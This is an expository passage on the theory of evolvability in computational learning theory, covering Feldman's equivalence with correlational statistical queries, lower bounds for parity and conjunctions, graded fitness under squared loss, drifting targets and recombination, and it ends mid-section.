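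Kanade and colleagues largely removed the problem. Their genomes follow an existing hypothesis with probability 1 − ε/2 and run Feldman's simulation with probability ε/2. When the simulation finishes, its output replaces the old hypothesis and a new simulation begins. With high probability, performance never falls more than ε below its starting value. Their result on slowly drifting targets also depends on this design, because the simulations keep restarting and so the search for a better hypothesis never ends.

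The equivalence also holds without Valiant's sharp line between beneficial and neutral mutations. In nature, a slightly better mutant has only slightly better odds of being selected. Feldman proved that any CSQ learner can still be turned into an evolutionary process as long as selection gives noticeably better mutants noticeably better odds, though this proof requires a particular starting genome.

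### Evolvability over a fixed distribution

CSQs seem much weaker than general statistical queries, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, proved a lemma that splits any statistical query into a part that ignores the labels and a correlational part. If ψ(x, b) is the query function for input x and label b, then

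E[ψ(x, f(x))] = E[(ψ(x, 1) + ψ(x, −1))/2] + E[(ψ(x, 1) − ψ(x, −1))/2 × f(x)].

For any input x with label +1, the two terms add up to ψ(x, 1). If the label is −1, the second term changes sign, so they add up to ψ(x, −1). A learner that needs an answer to within τ can estimate each part to within τ/2.

Kearns's method for conjunctions, for example, uses a query for the probability that xi is off and the label is yes. By the lemma, this equals half the probability that xi is off plus half the average of f(x) over all inputs, counting inputs where xi is on as 0. Suppose the target is "x1 and x4" and the inputs are uniform. For x1, the two parts are 1/4 and −1/4, which sum to 0. For x2, they are 1/4 and −1/8, which sum to 1/8. These sums are the values the general query would return.

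The part of a query that ignores the labels depends only on D. If D is fixed in advance and a program can generate inputs from it, the mutation procedure can include that program and estimate this part without selection. Selection then only has to supply the correlational part, so every class that is SQ learnable over such a distribution is also evolvable over it.

This theorem greatly enlarged the set of classes known to be evolvable. Valiant had previously proved evolvability only for monotone conjunctions and disjunctions under uniform inputs. The theorem adds linear threshold functions, which output yes when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, for instance when 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − x4 is at least 4, with each xi equal to 1 or 0. A gene that switches on when its activators sufficiently outweigh its repressors computes such a function. The class includes all conjunctions, disjunctions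 and majority functions. Learning theorists have had SQ algorithms for it since the 1990s, so it is evolvable over any fixed distribution that a program can sample. Selection can therefore evolve the majority functions that Fidalgo and Ye's program failed on, given other mutations and enough experiences.

The condition that D is fixed matters because the mutation procedure has no access to the organism's experiences, so it must contain the statistics of the environment from the outset. Suppose the procedure is built for an environment where x1 is off half the time, but x1 is actually off only a tenth of the time. For the target "x1 and x4", the part of the query that ignores the labels should be 0.05, but the procedure uses 0.25. Adding the correlational part, −0.05, gives 0.20 instead of the correct 0, so the learner removes x1, which belongs to the rule. Some SQ-learnable classes have no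 single procedure that works for every distribution, though a fitness measure other than correlation can give selection access to the missing information.

Learners that use only CSQs have an advantage when labels are unreliable. Suppose that bad luck reverses the benefit or penalty of a response with a probability η(x) that varies with the situation. The average of φ times the noisy label is then E[φ(x)f(x)(1 − 2η(x))]. Apart from a constant factor, this is φ's correlation with the true target over a distribution that gives less weight to unreliable situations. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian, 2020) uses this to show that CSQ learners can approach the lowest achievable error even if η(x) comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 on some inputs, as long as the noise is not too strong on average. A general SQ learner cannot do the same without knowing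 η(x), because it would have to estimate the part of its queries that does not depend on labels over the altered distribution. But the result requires the class to be learnable by CSQs over that altered distribution too, which is unknown. Few classes meet this condition without further assumptions, so the paper applies the result to linear threshold functions only where both the inputs and the noise are spherically symmetric.

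### Srivastava's objection

*Evolvability need not imply learnability* (Srivastava, 2009) disputes the inference from evolvability to learnability. It argues that monotone DNFs are evolvable under uniform inputs if the number of conjunctions is known, but that this is not enough to make them PAC learnable. Their PAC learnability was then a long-standing open problem.

Srivastava's argument depends on replacing Valiant's measure of performance. It compares each conjunction in the genome separately with each conjunction in the ideal function, then combines the correlations, for example by taking the largest or smallest. Selection in Valiant's model has no access to these separate correlations, and a CSQ oracle for the ideal function could not supply them either. The objection therefore applies to a different model and does not affect Feldman's theorem.

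The replacement measures also have problems. Suppose the ideal function is "x1x2 or x3x4" and the inputs are uniform. A genome with x1x2 in both places gets a perfect score on the largest-correlation measure, although its actual performance is 5/8. The ideal function itself scores only 1/4 on the smallest-correlation measure, because x1x2 and x3x4 correlate weakly with each other. A genome with x1x2x3x4 in both places scores 5/8 on that measure, so selection would prefer it to the ideal function, even though its actual performance is 1/4.

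Srivastava changes the measure on the grounds that "x1 or x2 or x3" correlates highly with "x1x4x5 or x2x4x6 or x3x7x8" despite having quite a different structure. Under uniform inputs, the correlation is actually about −0.12. In any case, PAC learning requires only that a hypothesis give the right answers, whatever its structure.

Under Valiant's measure, the answer depends on the number of conjunctions. If this number is a constant k, one can rewrite the function as an "and" of clauses with at most k conditions each. There are only polynomially many such clauses, so Kearns's method for conjunctions can learn the function, and by Feldman's theorem the function is evolvable under uniform inputs. Foroughmand-Araabi and colleagues proved that the class is not evolvable if the number of conjunctions may grow with n. Srivastava's idea of rewarding each conjunction separately is closer to Valiant's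 evolvable target pursuit, in which each part is useful before the whole exists.

### Whether genomes could work this way

In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant explain why biologists might care where the limit lies. The human genome has about 20,000 genes, and the expression of each depends on the proteins that the others produce. The class of these regulatory functions must be large enough to include functions that can carry out the complex tasks life requires, but small enough for an evolutionary process to keep the network working as conditions change. Because evolvable classes are CSQ learnable, CSQ learnability sets an upper limit on these functions. This limit applies to real organisms to the extent that selection acts on their total performance against a fixed target.

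Feldman's converse has much less direct bearing on biology. For his construction to run in a cell, the genome would need to store a record of past selection outcomes. The machinery of mutation would have to read this record, compute a learning algorithm's next query, and write the corresponding function into the DNA, all at mutation rates tuned to the length of the run. Like the appended 0s, many real mutations have no effect on the phenotype, but biologists know of no mechanism that uses them as instructions for such a computation.

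The course of evolution would also look quite unlike Darwin's account of the eye or Valiant's process for conjunctions, in which earlier improvements become part of the final result. In the run with two comparisons, performance stays at 1/8 or below until a single mutation produces the complete solution. The earlier gains only store answers, and the final function does not build on them. Selection provides measurements, which the mutation procedure uses to design the solution.

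Feldman writes that his general transformations produce algorithms that are "not necessarily the most natural and efficient", and recommends using them as a basis for finding simpler ones. Feldman and Valiant likewise ask for evolutionary algorithms for basic classes that use simple mutations and converge quickly over many natural distributions. Kanade and colleagues found one for linear threshold functions with a threshold of zero, when the input distribution is spherically symmetric. The genome in their algorithm is a list of weights, and each mutation rotates the weights slightly. Until the genome is close to the target, at least one of these rotations measurably improves performance, so the lineage can improve steadily without keeping a record or simulating a learner.

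## Functions that selection cannot learn

An odd parity function outputs yes when an odd number of the conditions in its hidden subset S are on. Valiant observed that parity functions are not evolvable, even when inputs are uniformly distributed. This follows from Kearns's earlier proof that statistical queries cannot learn them efficiently.

### Parity under uniform inputs

Two parity functions with different subsets are uncorrelated. At least one condition, say x7, is in one subset but not the other, so switching x7 reverses the answer of one function and leaves the other unchanged. In each pair of inputs that differ only in x7, the two functions agree on one input and disagree on the other, so their correlation is 0. If the target is the parity of 25 conditions, a genome that computes the parity of 24 of them performs no better than random guessing.

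A query function φ that is not itself a parity can correlate with several parities at once. For example, "x1 and x2" has a correlation of 1/2 or −1/2 with four of them, the parities on {x1}, {x2}, {x1, x2} and the empty set. The squares of these four correlations add up to 1. Parseval's identity, from Fourier analysis, implies that the squared correlations add up to at most 1 for any φ with values between −1 and 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with φ.

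Suppose that the oracle answers 0 to every query. For each query, this answer is valid for all but at most 1/τ² of the possible target parities. With n = 50 and τ = 0.01, there are 2^50 parities, about 10^15, and each query rules out at most 10^4 of them. Until the learner has made about 10^11 queries, at least two parities remain possible. Any two parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no hypothesis can have an error below 1/4 on both. Choosing queries at random does not help much. If the target is also random, a million queries have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an informative answer.

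Each mutant that selection tests counts as one query. A large population of bacteria could supply 10^11 mutants, but the number of queries needed doubles with each additional condition and reaches about 10^26 with 100 conditions. A finer tolerance τ reduces the number of queries, but measuring performance to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² experiences, so the total number of experiences stays near 2^n for n conditions.

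The parity runs by Fidalgo and Ye succeeded only at n = 5, and most are too small to test this theorem. At their tolerance of 0.01, the lower bound is less than one query for n = 10 and about 100 queries for n = 20. The failures at those sizes must be partly due to the program's own mutations.

A learner that sees individual examples can find a parity easily. Let a_i be 1 if condition i is in S and 0 if it is not. Each labelled example then gives an equation stating whether the sum of a_i over the conditions that are on is odd or even. Suppose there are three conditions, and the label is yes when only x1 and x2 are on, yes when only x2 and x3 are on, and no when all three are on. Then a1 + a2 is odd, a2 + a3 is odd, and a1 + a2 + a3 is even. The first and third equations give a3 = 1, so a2 = 0 and a1 = 1. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in about n³ steps, or 125,000 for n = 50, and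 random inputs supply enough independent equations after about 52 examples on average. But every label must be correct, because one wrong equation can change the whole solution.

### Unknown distributions

The same kind of counting applies to other classes. The SQ dimension of a class over a given distribution is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d. For parities under uniform inputs, it is 2^n. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that this dimension determines how many queries weak learning takes, as *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* recounts. A weak learner only has to reach a performance of one over a polynomial, which is slightly better than guessing. A class is weakly evolvable if selection can reliably reach that performance.

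Some classes fail even this test when one mutation procedure has to work for every distribution. If a CSQ learner receives 0 as the answer to every query, its queries and final hypothesis form a list that does not depend on the target or the distribution. For any target and distribution, if no query on the list correlates noticeably with the target, then the zeros were valid answers and the final hypothesis must correlate with it. A single list of polynomial length must therefore contain a noticeably correlated function for every target over every distribution. A learner with general statistical queries avoids this restriction because it can query the distribution itself and adapt its list.

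By the minimax theorem of game theory, such a list exists only if every target is a majority vote among polynomially many functions from the list, with repeats allowed. Conjunctions meet this condition because a conjunction of k conditions is a majority vote among those conditions and k − 1 functions that always output false. On every input, the correct output gets at least one more vote than the incorrect one, so over any distribution at least one of the 2k − 1 functions has a performance of at least 1/(2k − 1).

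Decision lists do not meet the condition. A decision list is a series of rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer, such as "if x1 is on, yes; otherwise, if x2 is on, no; otherwise, if x3 is on, yes; otherwise, no." This example is equivalent to the threshold rule 4x1 − 2x2 + x3 ≥ 1, where each xi is 1 or 0. In longer lists of alternating rules, the weights must grow exponentially, so a vote among the conditions would need exponentially many copies of x1. Feldman proved that no other polynomial-size list of voters is enough either, using lower bounds from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute a function of their separate inputs.

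Decision lists are not even weakly evolvable over all distributions, and neither are linear threshold functions, which include every decision list. General statistical queries can nevertheless learn both classes without knowing the distribution in advance.

### Conjunctions over every distribution

Feldman and Valiant asked in 2008 whether conjunctions, which are weakly evolvable over all distributions, are also evolvable to high accuracy. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2018) proves that they are not, a result Feldman first published in 2011.

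The proof relies on a quantity called the CSQ dimension. Its definition involves an oracle that answers every query as if the target were some function ψ and the distribution were D, whatever the true target and distribution are. For this oracle, a learner needs a list of query functions and one hypothesis h. For every target f in the class and every distribution D′, either the true answer for some function on the list must differ from the oracle's by at least τ, or h must have error at most ε. The CSQ dimension is the smallest list length that is enough for every ψ and D. A learner's queries and output provide such a list and hypothesis, so it must make at least that many queries.

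Feldman then constructed distributions that hide the conditions in a conjunction. In the worked example with the target x1x2x3 and uniform inputs, x1 alone had a performance of 1/4 and the irrelevant x4 had 0. The following distribution removes that difference:

| Number of x1, x2 and x3 that are on | Combinations | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/26 |
| 2 | 3 | 5/26 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/26 |
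| 0 | 1 | 1/26 |

Now x1 agrees with the target half the time, so its performance is 0, the same as x4's. Only a query function that involves at least two of the three ideal conditions together can help identify the target. For a conjunction of k conditions, Feldman's distribution gives every parity of up to k/3 of them a performance of 0, and it changes no input's probability by more than a factor of three.

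The rest of the proof resembles the argument for parity. Feldman chose more than (n/8k)^(k/3) conjunctions of k conditions, no two of which share more than k/3 conditions. A parity of more than k/3 conditions can then help identify only one of them. By Parseval's identity, each query rules out at most 16/τ² conjunctions, so a learner needs at least τ²(n/8k)^(k/3)/16 queries. If k grows with n, even very slowly, this number eventually exceeds every polynomial.

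The theorem places only a weak limit on selection at biological sizes. It applies to errors below 2^(−k)/6, and a conjunction of k = 12 conditions is true for only one input in several thousand. Selection can detect those rare cases only if its tolerance is about as small as their frequency. For 20,000 genes and a tolerance of τ = 2^(−12), the bound requires only seven queries.

### Yu and Zhou's opposite answer

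Yu and Zhou (2009), in *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability*, had already given the opposite answer to Feldman and Valiant's question. They claimed that any class weakly evolvable over all distributions is also evolvable to high accuracy, and that conjunctions are therefore evolvable. This contradicts Feldman's theorem, because conjunctions are weakly evolvable.

Their argument uses boosting, which turns a weak learner into an accurate one by running it repeatedly and combining the results in a weighted vote. Before each run, boosting changes the distribution to emphasise the inputs that the vote so far gets wrong. In Yu and Zhou's version, an input with label f and current vote w gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(fw)). The weight is 0.95 if the vote is 3 in the wrong direction and 0.05 if it is 3 in the right direction.

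Computing correlations under these weights requires an average that does not involve the labels, which a learner cannot get from CSQs when the distribution is unknown. Yu and Zhou note that f × f is always 1, so a learner that knew f could multiply the query function by it and cancel the label. Since the learner doesn't know f, Yu and Zhou use the sign of the current vote instead. But this changes the weight to 1/(1 + e^|w|), which is 0.05 in both of the cases above, so the inputs that the vote gets wrong no longer receive the extra weight that boosting relies on.

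An algebraic error in the proof hides the problem. For a weak learner with an advantage of 1/p(n), Yu and Zhou multiply the main terms of a fraction by 12p(n) but not the error terms. Multiplying the error terms too raises the allowed error in the numerator from 1/(2p(n)) to 6, which is useless for estimating a correlation between −1 and 1. A finer tolerance would not fix this, since most of the error comes from the substitution. Feldman's theorem therefore still holds, and weak evolvability does not imply strong evolvability. Feldman concluded more broadly that traditional boosting algorithms cannot be adapted to CSQs.

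### Halfspaces with noisy labels

In *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020), Chen, Koehler and colleagues gave their own version of Feldman's lower bound and used it to settle a question about learning halfspaces from unreliable labels. A halfspace is a linear threshold function, usually with real numbers as inputs. Under Massart noise, each label is wrong with a probability η(x) that can vary with the input but never exceeds some η below one half. The best possible error, OPT, is the average of η(x). Efficient algorithms were known to reach an error close to η, which can be much higher than OPT. For example, if 40 percent of labels are wrong on a tenth of the inputs and none are wrong elsewhere, OPT is 4 percent but η is 40 percent.

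Anagnostides and colleagues obtained noise-tolerant learners by treating varying noise as a change of distribution, and Chen and colleagues did the reverse, treating a change of distribution as varying noise. Feldman's distributions differ from the uniform one by a proportion that shrinks exponentially with k, so a small amount of noise on uniform inputs can simulate any of them. An SQ algorithm that reached nearly optimal error under this noise would also learn conjunctions from CSQs over all of Feldman's distributions. Queries that ignore the labels would not help, because the learner already knows that the inputs are uniform.

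Chen and colleagues concluded that reaching an error of OPT + 2^(−k)/12 takes at least (n/8k)^(k/9) queries of tolerance (n/8k)^(−k/9). This was the first lower bound for learning halfspaces to optimal accuracy under Massart noise, and the SQ model covers all the algorithms then known for the problem. But in the hard cases OPT is within about a factor of two of η, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm whose error is a constant multiple of OPT. Such an algorithm would be a large improvement in the example with 4 and 40 percent.

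The connection also produces evolutionary algorithms. One existing method for learning noisy halfspaces, when inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, searches for small changes that reduce its error rate. Chen and colleagues point out that this method fits Valiant's framework almost directly and improves on the results of Kanade and colleagues for drifting targets.

### Four impediments to evolvability

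Since evolvability is a restricted form of learning, anything that prevents learning also prevents evolution. The impediments fall into four groups.

A class may contain too many functions for a polynomial number of experiences to narrow down. An example is the class of monotone functions, in which switching a condition on never changes a yes to a no. Under uniform inputs, a learner can do slightly better than guessing with polynomially many queries, but high accuracy takes exponentially many examples, even for a learner that sees individual examples and not just statistics about them.

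The form in which genomes represent functions can also prevent selection from learning them. A Boolean threshold function outputs yes when at least a certain number of the conditions in a hidden subset are on. Valiant showed that these functions are not evolvable if genomes must take the same form, unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve many problems that computer scientists believe are hard. PAC learners avoid this obstacle by giving the conditions arbitrary weights.

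Selection can also fail because it lacks an efficient way to use the information it can obtain, even when that information is enough to identify the target. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, constructed a class of functions for which this is the only obstacle. On a special set of inputs, the target's values encode a sample of labelled examples. On all other inputs, the target computes a circuit that the sample determines to good accuracy. Selection can recover the sample one bit at a time with polynomially many queries, but the mutation procedure must then find a circuit that fits it. No efficient procedure can do this if polynomial-size circuits are hard to learn, as standard cryptographic assumptions imply. The class is evolvable if the mutation procedure has unlimited computation.

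The last obstacle is that selection receives only averages. Only this obstacle explains why selection cannot learn parity, because parity can be learned from few examples, with little computation and in its natural representation.

### Parity in organisms

The theory predicts that selection will not produce mechanisms that compute the parity of many conditions in a single stage. Finding no such mechanisms in cells would be only weak evidence for the theory, because they would probably be of little use anyway. A large parity changes value whenever any one of its conditions changes, so it is extremely sensitive to error. If a cell misreads each of 25 conditions 2 percent of the time, its performance on their parity is only 0.36, even with a perfect circuit.

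The parity of only two unknown conditions is evolvable in principle, because the number of possible pairs grows polynomially with the number of genes. For 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million pairs. A larger parity could also evolve in stages, as in Valiant's evolvable target pursuit, if each intermediate parity benefited the organism.

None of these theorems shows that a particular trait could not have evolved, because evolvability is a property of a class of functions. But any single procedure with polynomial resources fails on almost all parity functions, so a large parity could evolve in one stage only if the mutations happened to favour it. Lineages that repeatedly evolved new large parities as the required subset changed would be stronger evidence against the theory than a single case.

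The result on conjunctions is less relevant to individual traits, because it depends on a distribution designed to hide each particular target, and natural environments have no evident reason to be arranged that way. The positive results are also limited, because they assume that the ideal function belongs exactly to the class. If the ideal function is only close to a monotone conjunction, finding a conjunction that performs nearly as well as the best one can take more than polynomially many statistical queries, even under uniform inputs.

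## Graded fitness, sex and moving targets

Feldman proved that conjunctions are not evolvable over every distribution when fitness depends only on how often yes-or-no responses are right. For many genes, however, the amount of protein a cell makes can vary almost continuously, and making slightly too little usually does less harm than making none. Feldman took the negative result as a sign that yes-or-no feedback is too limited, and showed that a graded measure of fitness removes the obstacle.

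### Squared loss

Suppose that an organism's response φ(x) can be any number from −1 to 1, while the ideal response f(x) is still either −1 or 1. A loss function L sets the penalty for each response, and performance is 1 − 2E[L(f, φ)]/L(−1, 1), which again runs from −1 to 1. If the loss is linear, |f − φ|, performance equals the correlation E[fφ], as in Valiant's model. If the loss is squared, (f − φ)², performance is

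1/2 + E[fφ] − E[φ²]/2.

The last term depends on how often the organism meets situations in which it responds strongly, not on the ideal function. It therefore provides a way to measure the distribution of inputs through selection.

This information was missing when a mutation procedure wrongly assumed that x1 was off half the time. The target was "x1 and x4", and x1 was actually off a tenth of the time. Under squared loss, a genome that responds 1 when x1 is off and 0 otherwise has a performance of 0.35. A genome that responds −1 instead of 1 has 0.55, and one that always responds 0 has 0.5. The first two average 0.45, which is 0.05 less than the performance of the genome that always responds 0. This difference is half the probability that x1 is off, which is the probability the procedure needed. Under linear loss, the first two performances would be −0.1 and 0.1, and such a pair averages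 0 however often x1 is off.

The extra information requires both graded responses and a nonlinear loss. If every response is −1 or 1, φ² is always 1 and performance is the same under every loss function. Choosing randomly between −1 and 1 is not equivalent to giving an intermediate response. Under squared loss, a cell that responds −1 or 1 with equal probability has a performance of 0, whereas one that always responds 0 has a performance of 0.5.

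In 2009 Feldman showed how the choice of loss function determines which classes are evolvable. A loss function L is quasi-linear if L(1, y) + L(−1, y) = L(−1, 1) for every response y. Linear loss is quasi-linear, but squared loss is not, because at y = 0 the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. With a quasi-linear loss, the evolvable classes are those learnable from correlational statistical queries (CSQs). With any other loss that meets a few mild conditions, they are all the classes learnable from general statistical queries, even if the distribution is unknown. Linear threshold functions and decision lists therefore become evolvable over every distribution, but parity functions are still not evolvable.

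The theorem concerns polynomial limits, so it applies equally to a strong bend in the loss function and a slight one. In practice, if the bend is a hundred times weaker, so is the signal about the distribution, and measuring it takes about 10,000 times as many experiences.

### Evolution without setbacks

Feldman's 2009 proof still relies on genomes that record the answers to queries. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* replaces the record with steady improvement. If a mutation adds a small multiple γ of some function g to the response, performance under squared loss changes by

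γE[(f − φ)g] − γ²E[g²]/2.

The first term measures how well g correlates with the remaining error, f − φ. Under linear loss the change would be γE[fg], which does not depend on what the genome already gets right. Squared loss therefore gives more weight to the inputs with the largest errors, much as boosting does, and selection benefits from this without any information about the distribution.

Feldman proved that if a class is SQ learnable over a fixed distribution, then for every genome that is not yet accurate there is a short list of functions, one of which has a correlation of at least some γ with the remaining error. Adding γ times that function reduces the average squared error by at least γ². Cutting any response outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearest limit brings it closer to the target. The proof allows 8/γ² generations, or 800 if γ is 0.1. This kind of evolution is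 monotone, meaning that with high probability performance never falls below its starting value.

Squared loss can distinguish a relevant variable from an irrelevant one even when both have the same correlation with the target. In the previous section's example, the target was x1x2x3, and both x1 and the irrelevant x4 had a correlation of 0 with it. The target is true on only one input in 26, so the best constant response is −12/13. Suppose that a genome evolves this response first. If each variable counts as 1 when on and −1 when off, x1 has a correlation of 0.071 with the remaining error, while x4 still has a correlation of 0. Adding 0.071 times x1 to the response then raises performance by 0.0025, and adding 0.071 times x4 lowers it by the same amount.

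Feldman's first algorithm of this kind that works for every distribution handled conjunctions and disjunctions with very simple mutations. For disjunctions, each mutation either adds a little of one condition to the response or subtracts a small constant. With ten conditions and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed improvement is only about 10^−15 per generation. No population could detect a gain that small, although actual gains may be far larger.

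Feldman's 2011 analysis improved the guaranteed gain from the order of ε^6 to ε² and extended the method to linear threshold functions with a large margin. The margin is the distance from the threshold to the nearest input, after scaling the inputs to length at most 1 and the weights to length 1. The resources needed grow as the square of one over the margin. A conjunction of three conditions chosen from ten has a margin of about 0.09, while a conjunction of three chosen from 20,000 has a margin of about 0.002. Long decision lists can have exponentially small margins, so only the general construction with recorded answers applies to them.

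### Real-valued targets

The ideal amount of a protein may be a matter of degree. *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions* (Paul Valiant, 2012) extends Leslie Valiant's model to ideal functions whose inputs and outputs are lists of real numbers. He proved that linear functions, and polynomials of any fixed degree, are evolvable over every distribution on a bounded region. One algorithm works for all of these distributions and for every convex loss function. A loss function is convex if the penalty for a response midway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties.

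For any given input, a polynomial's output is linear in its coefficients. A convex loss is therefore convex in the coefficients, so it has no false optimum where a search could get stuck. Optimisation methods can find the minimum from approximate measurements of the loss, and a version of Feldman's construction turns such a method into an evolutionary process. The coefficients and inputs must be bounded, since otherwise an extremely rare but enormous input could dominate the average loss without appearing in a sample.

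Linear loss now causes no difficulty. This is consistent with Feldman's condition because absolute error is linear only when the target is at one end of the range of responses. With a target of 0.3, a response can be too high or too low, so the loss has a kink at 0.3.

Paul Valiant also analysed a simpler process in which each mutation adds a random vector to the coefficients. Small steps gain too little to measure, and large ones overshoot. The right size is unknown, so the process picks each mutation's size at random from a wide range of scales. Under squared loss, a step of the right size in a random direction produces a measurable improvement at least a quarter of the time. In simulations the process also converged quickly under other losses, although with absolute error it seemed to depend on sometimes accepting offspring that were worse than their parents.

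The number of coefficients limits how far this result applies to large genomes. A polynomial of degree two in ten variables has 66 coefficients, but one of degree three in 20,000 variables has about 1.3 trillion. According to *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017), neither of Paul Valiant's methods is known to be stable, or to find a nearly optimal polynomial when the ideal function is not a polynomial.

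### Genomes with few connections

A cell cannot connect every gene to every other. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions*, by Elaine Angelino and Varun Kanade, cites a yeast network of 157 transcription factors (proteins that regulate genes) and 4,410 genes. Each gene had 2.9 regulators on average, and only about 45 genes had 15 or more. The chains of regulation are also short, because making enough protein at each step takes about as long as a cell takes to divide.

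Angelino and Kanade therefore asked whether a genome that uses few conditions can evolve towards a linear function of only k conditions. They showed that it can under squared loss, if a little independent noise blurs every input. Mutations rescale all the weights, change one weight, or add or swap a condition. The number of generations depends on k, the noise, the range of the target's weights and the accuracy, but not on n. The number of mutants tested in each generation does grow with n.

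The guarantee limits the genome only loosely, to 5,184(k/Δ)⁴(u/l)² conditions, where Δ is the standard deviation of the noise, at most 1, and u and l are upper and lower bounds on the sizes of the target's weights. For k = 3, this limit is about 420,000 even in the most favourable case, whereas a human cell has only thousands of transcription factors. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* also contains a second theorem, in which the genome never uses more than k conditions, but it requires selection to take one of the best mutants every time, a starting genome with no connections, and correlations between conditions of at most 1/(2k), or 1/6 when k = 3.

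### Targets that move

Evolution with steady improvement can also follow a changing target. Kanade and colleagues allow the ideal function to change on up to a fraction Δ of inputs in each generation. (This Δ is unrelated to the noise above.) After an initial period, the organism's performance at any given later time must be at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε.

They proved that this is possible whenever every inaccurate genome has some mutant that performs better by at least 1/b, for a polynomial b. Selection uses a tolerance of 1/(2b) and enough experiences to measure each performance to within 1/(8b), so the surviving mutant gains at least 1/(4b) against the current target. If Δ is at most 1/(16b), the next change in the target lowers performance by at most 1/(8b). The lineage therefore still gains at least 1/(8b) per generation and can climb from −1 to 1 in 16b generations.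 If b is 100, the limit is 1,600 generations, and the target may change on up to one input in 1,600 each generation. With 100 mutants per generation and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires about 20 million experiences.

For linear separators, or threshold functions with a threshold of zero, the tolerated change per generation is of order ε/n when the inputs are spherically symmetric. Two such separators disagree on a share of inputs proportional to the angle between them. With n = 100 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring the constant factor, the target can turn by about 0.09 degrees per generation, so it could reverse completely in 2,000 generations while the population still tracked it. This gradual drift is more plausible than drift in a short conjunction, where any change affects more than a small share of inputs. Kanade and colleagues also gave an algorithm for product normal distributions, in which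 each coordinate of the input follows its own independent bell curve, but it tolerates less drift.

Their result for all evolvable classes allows far less drift because it relies on Feldman's simulation of queries. For the run with two comparisons described earlier, their formula allows the target to change on only about one input in 820,000 when ε is 0.05. The simulation is also only quasi-monotone, since performance may dip by up to ε. Feldman's algorithms for squared loss improve by a measurable amount in every generation until they are accurate, so they resist drift without the simulation.

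### Recombination

In Valiant's original model each organism has one parent, so no organism can inherit useful changes from two separate lineages. Kanade's *Evolution with Recombination* (2011) adds a second parent. As Reyzin describes the model, a program called a recombinator takes two genomes and produces a polynomial number of possible descendants, or none if the two cannot mate.

This makes evolution resemble a parallel CSQ learner, in which polynomially many processors each send a query at once and then share the results. Kanade proved that if such a learner needs T rounds of queries, evolution with recombination needs on the order of T log²(n/ε) generations. Different members of the population can test different queries in the same generation, and mating can combine the answers. If each mating merged the records of two parents, 15 rounds of mating could collect 20,000 answers.

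Kearns's method for conjunctions tests each condition independently, so over a known distribution a parallel learner can test them all at once (T = 1). For 20,000 conditions and ε = 0.05, log²(n/ε) is about 350, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant factor. Feldman's asexual construction answers the same queries one after another, which takes at least 20,000 generations. Reducing the number of generations requires a larger population, since all the variants must be present together, each with enough experiences to measure its performance.

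Sex offers much less advantage when a fast asexual process already exists. Under uniform inputs, an asexual process that adds, deletes and swaps conditions needs at most 12 generations at this accuracy, regardless of n. Sex gives no advantage to a learner whose every query depends on the previous answer, because its queries cannot run in parallel. One processor can do the work of polynomially many in polynomial time, so recombination in this model can speed up evolution but does not make any new class evolvable. This speedup is separate from how much information selection adds to a sexual population.

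The recombinator is also more powerful than biological sex. It can be any efficient program that computes a new genome from two existing ones, whereas chromosomes mostly exchange matching segments. Kanade's theorem therefore shows how much time combining two genomes could save, but not that ordinary crossover saves as much.

### Frequency-dependent selection

In frequency-dependent selection, an organism's fitness depends on how common the other types in the population are. Artem Kaznatcheev has argued that this enlarges the set of functions that can evolve. He assumes that the population alters the distribution of experiences in a way that helps the search.

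A parity function shows how large the effect could be. With 50 conditions and uniform inputs, a parity that differs from the target in a single condition performs no better than guessing. Suppose instead that competitors or prey change the environment so that each condition is on one time in 50, independently of the rest. A parity that differs from the target in d conditions then has a performance of 0.96^d. Correcting any one condition raises performance by at least 0.005, so a lineage can reach the exact target in at most 50 steps. It will then respond correctly under uniform inputs too.

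This does not contradict the theorem on parity, because that theorem concerns uniform inputs. The example also does not strictly need frequency dependence, since a fixed environment with the same rare conditions would work equally well. The population matters only if it creates such an environment, keeps it in place until the search ends and leaves the ideal function unchanged. An ecological interaction could just as easily make a target harder to find as easier, and the model does not predict which.

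### Results that depend on the fitness measure

Feldman found that, among the variations he studied, only the loss function and the requirement of monotonicity affect which classes are evolvable. Changing the selection rule or using one fixed tolerance makes no difference. The main results for the two measures are:

| Class and distribution | Agreement only | Squared loss, graded responses |
|---|---|---|
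| Functions that are true for a single input, every distribution | Evolvable | Evolvable |
| Conjunctions of growing length, every distribution | Not evolvable | Evolvable, monotonically |
| Linear threshold functions, every distribution | Not evolvable | Evolvable; monotonically if the margin is large |
| Any SQ-learnable class, one known distribution | Evolvable, quasi-monotonically | Evolvable, monotonically |
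| Parity functions, uniform inputs | Not evolvable | Not evolvable |

The first row answers Valiant's question of whether any nontrivial class is evolvable over every distribution, though it is a very simple class.

Changing the fitness measure affects only the results for unknown distributions. Under Feldman's condition, the relevant biological question is whether, when the ideal response is all or nothing, half the ideal amount of a protein brings exactly half the benefit. If it does not, and selection can detect the difference, the restriction to correlational queries no longer applies.

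## How many experiences evolution needs

Selection can act on a difference in performance only if the difference shows up in the experiences a population has. The definition of evolvability requires the number of experiences to be polynomial, but a polynomial can still be enormous.

### Telling a small gain from luck

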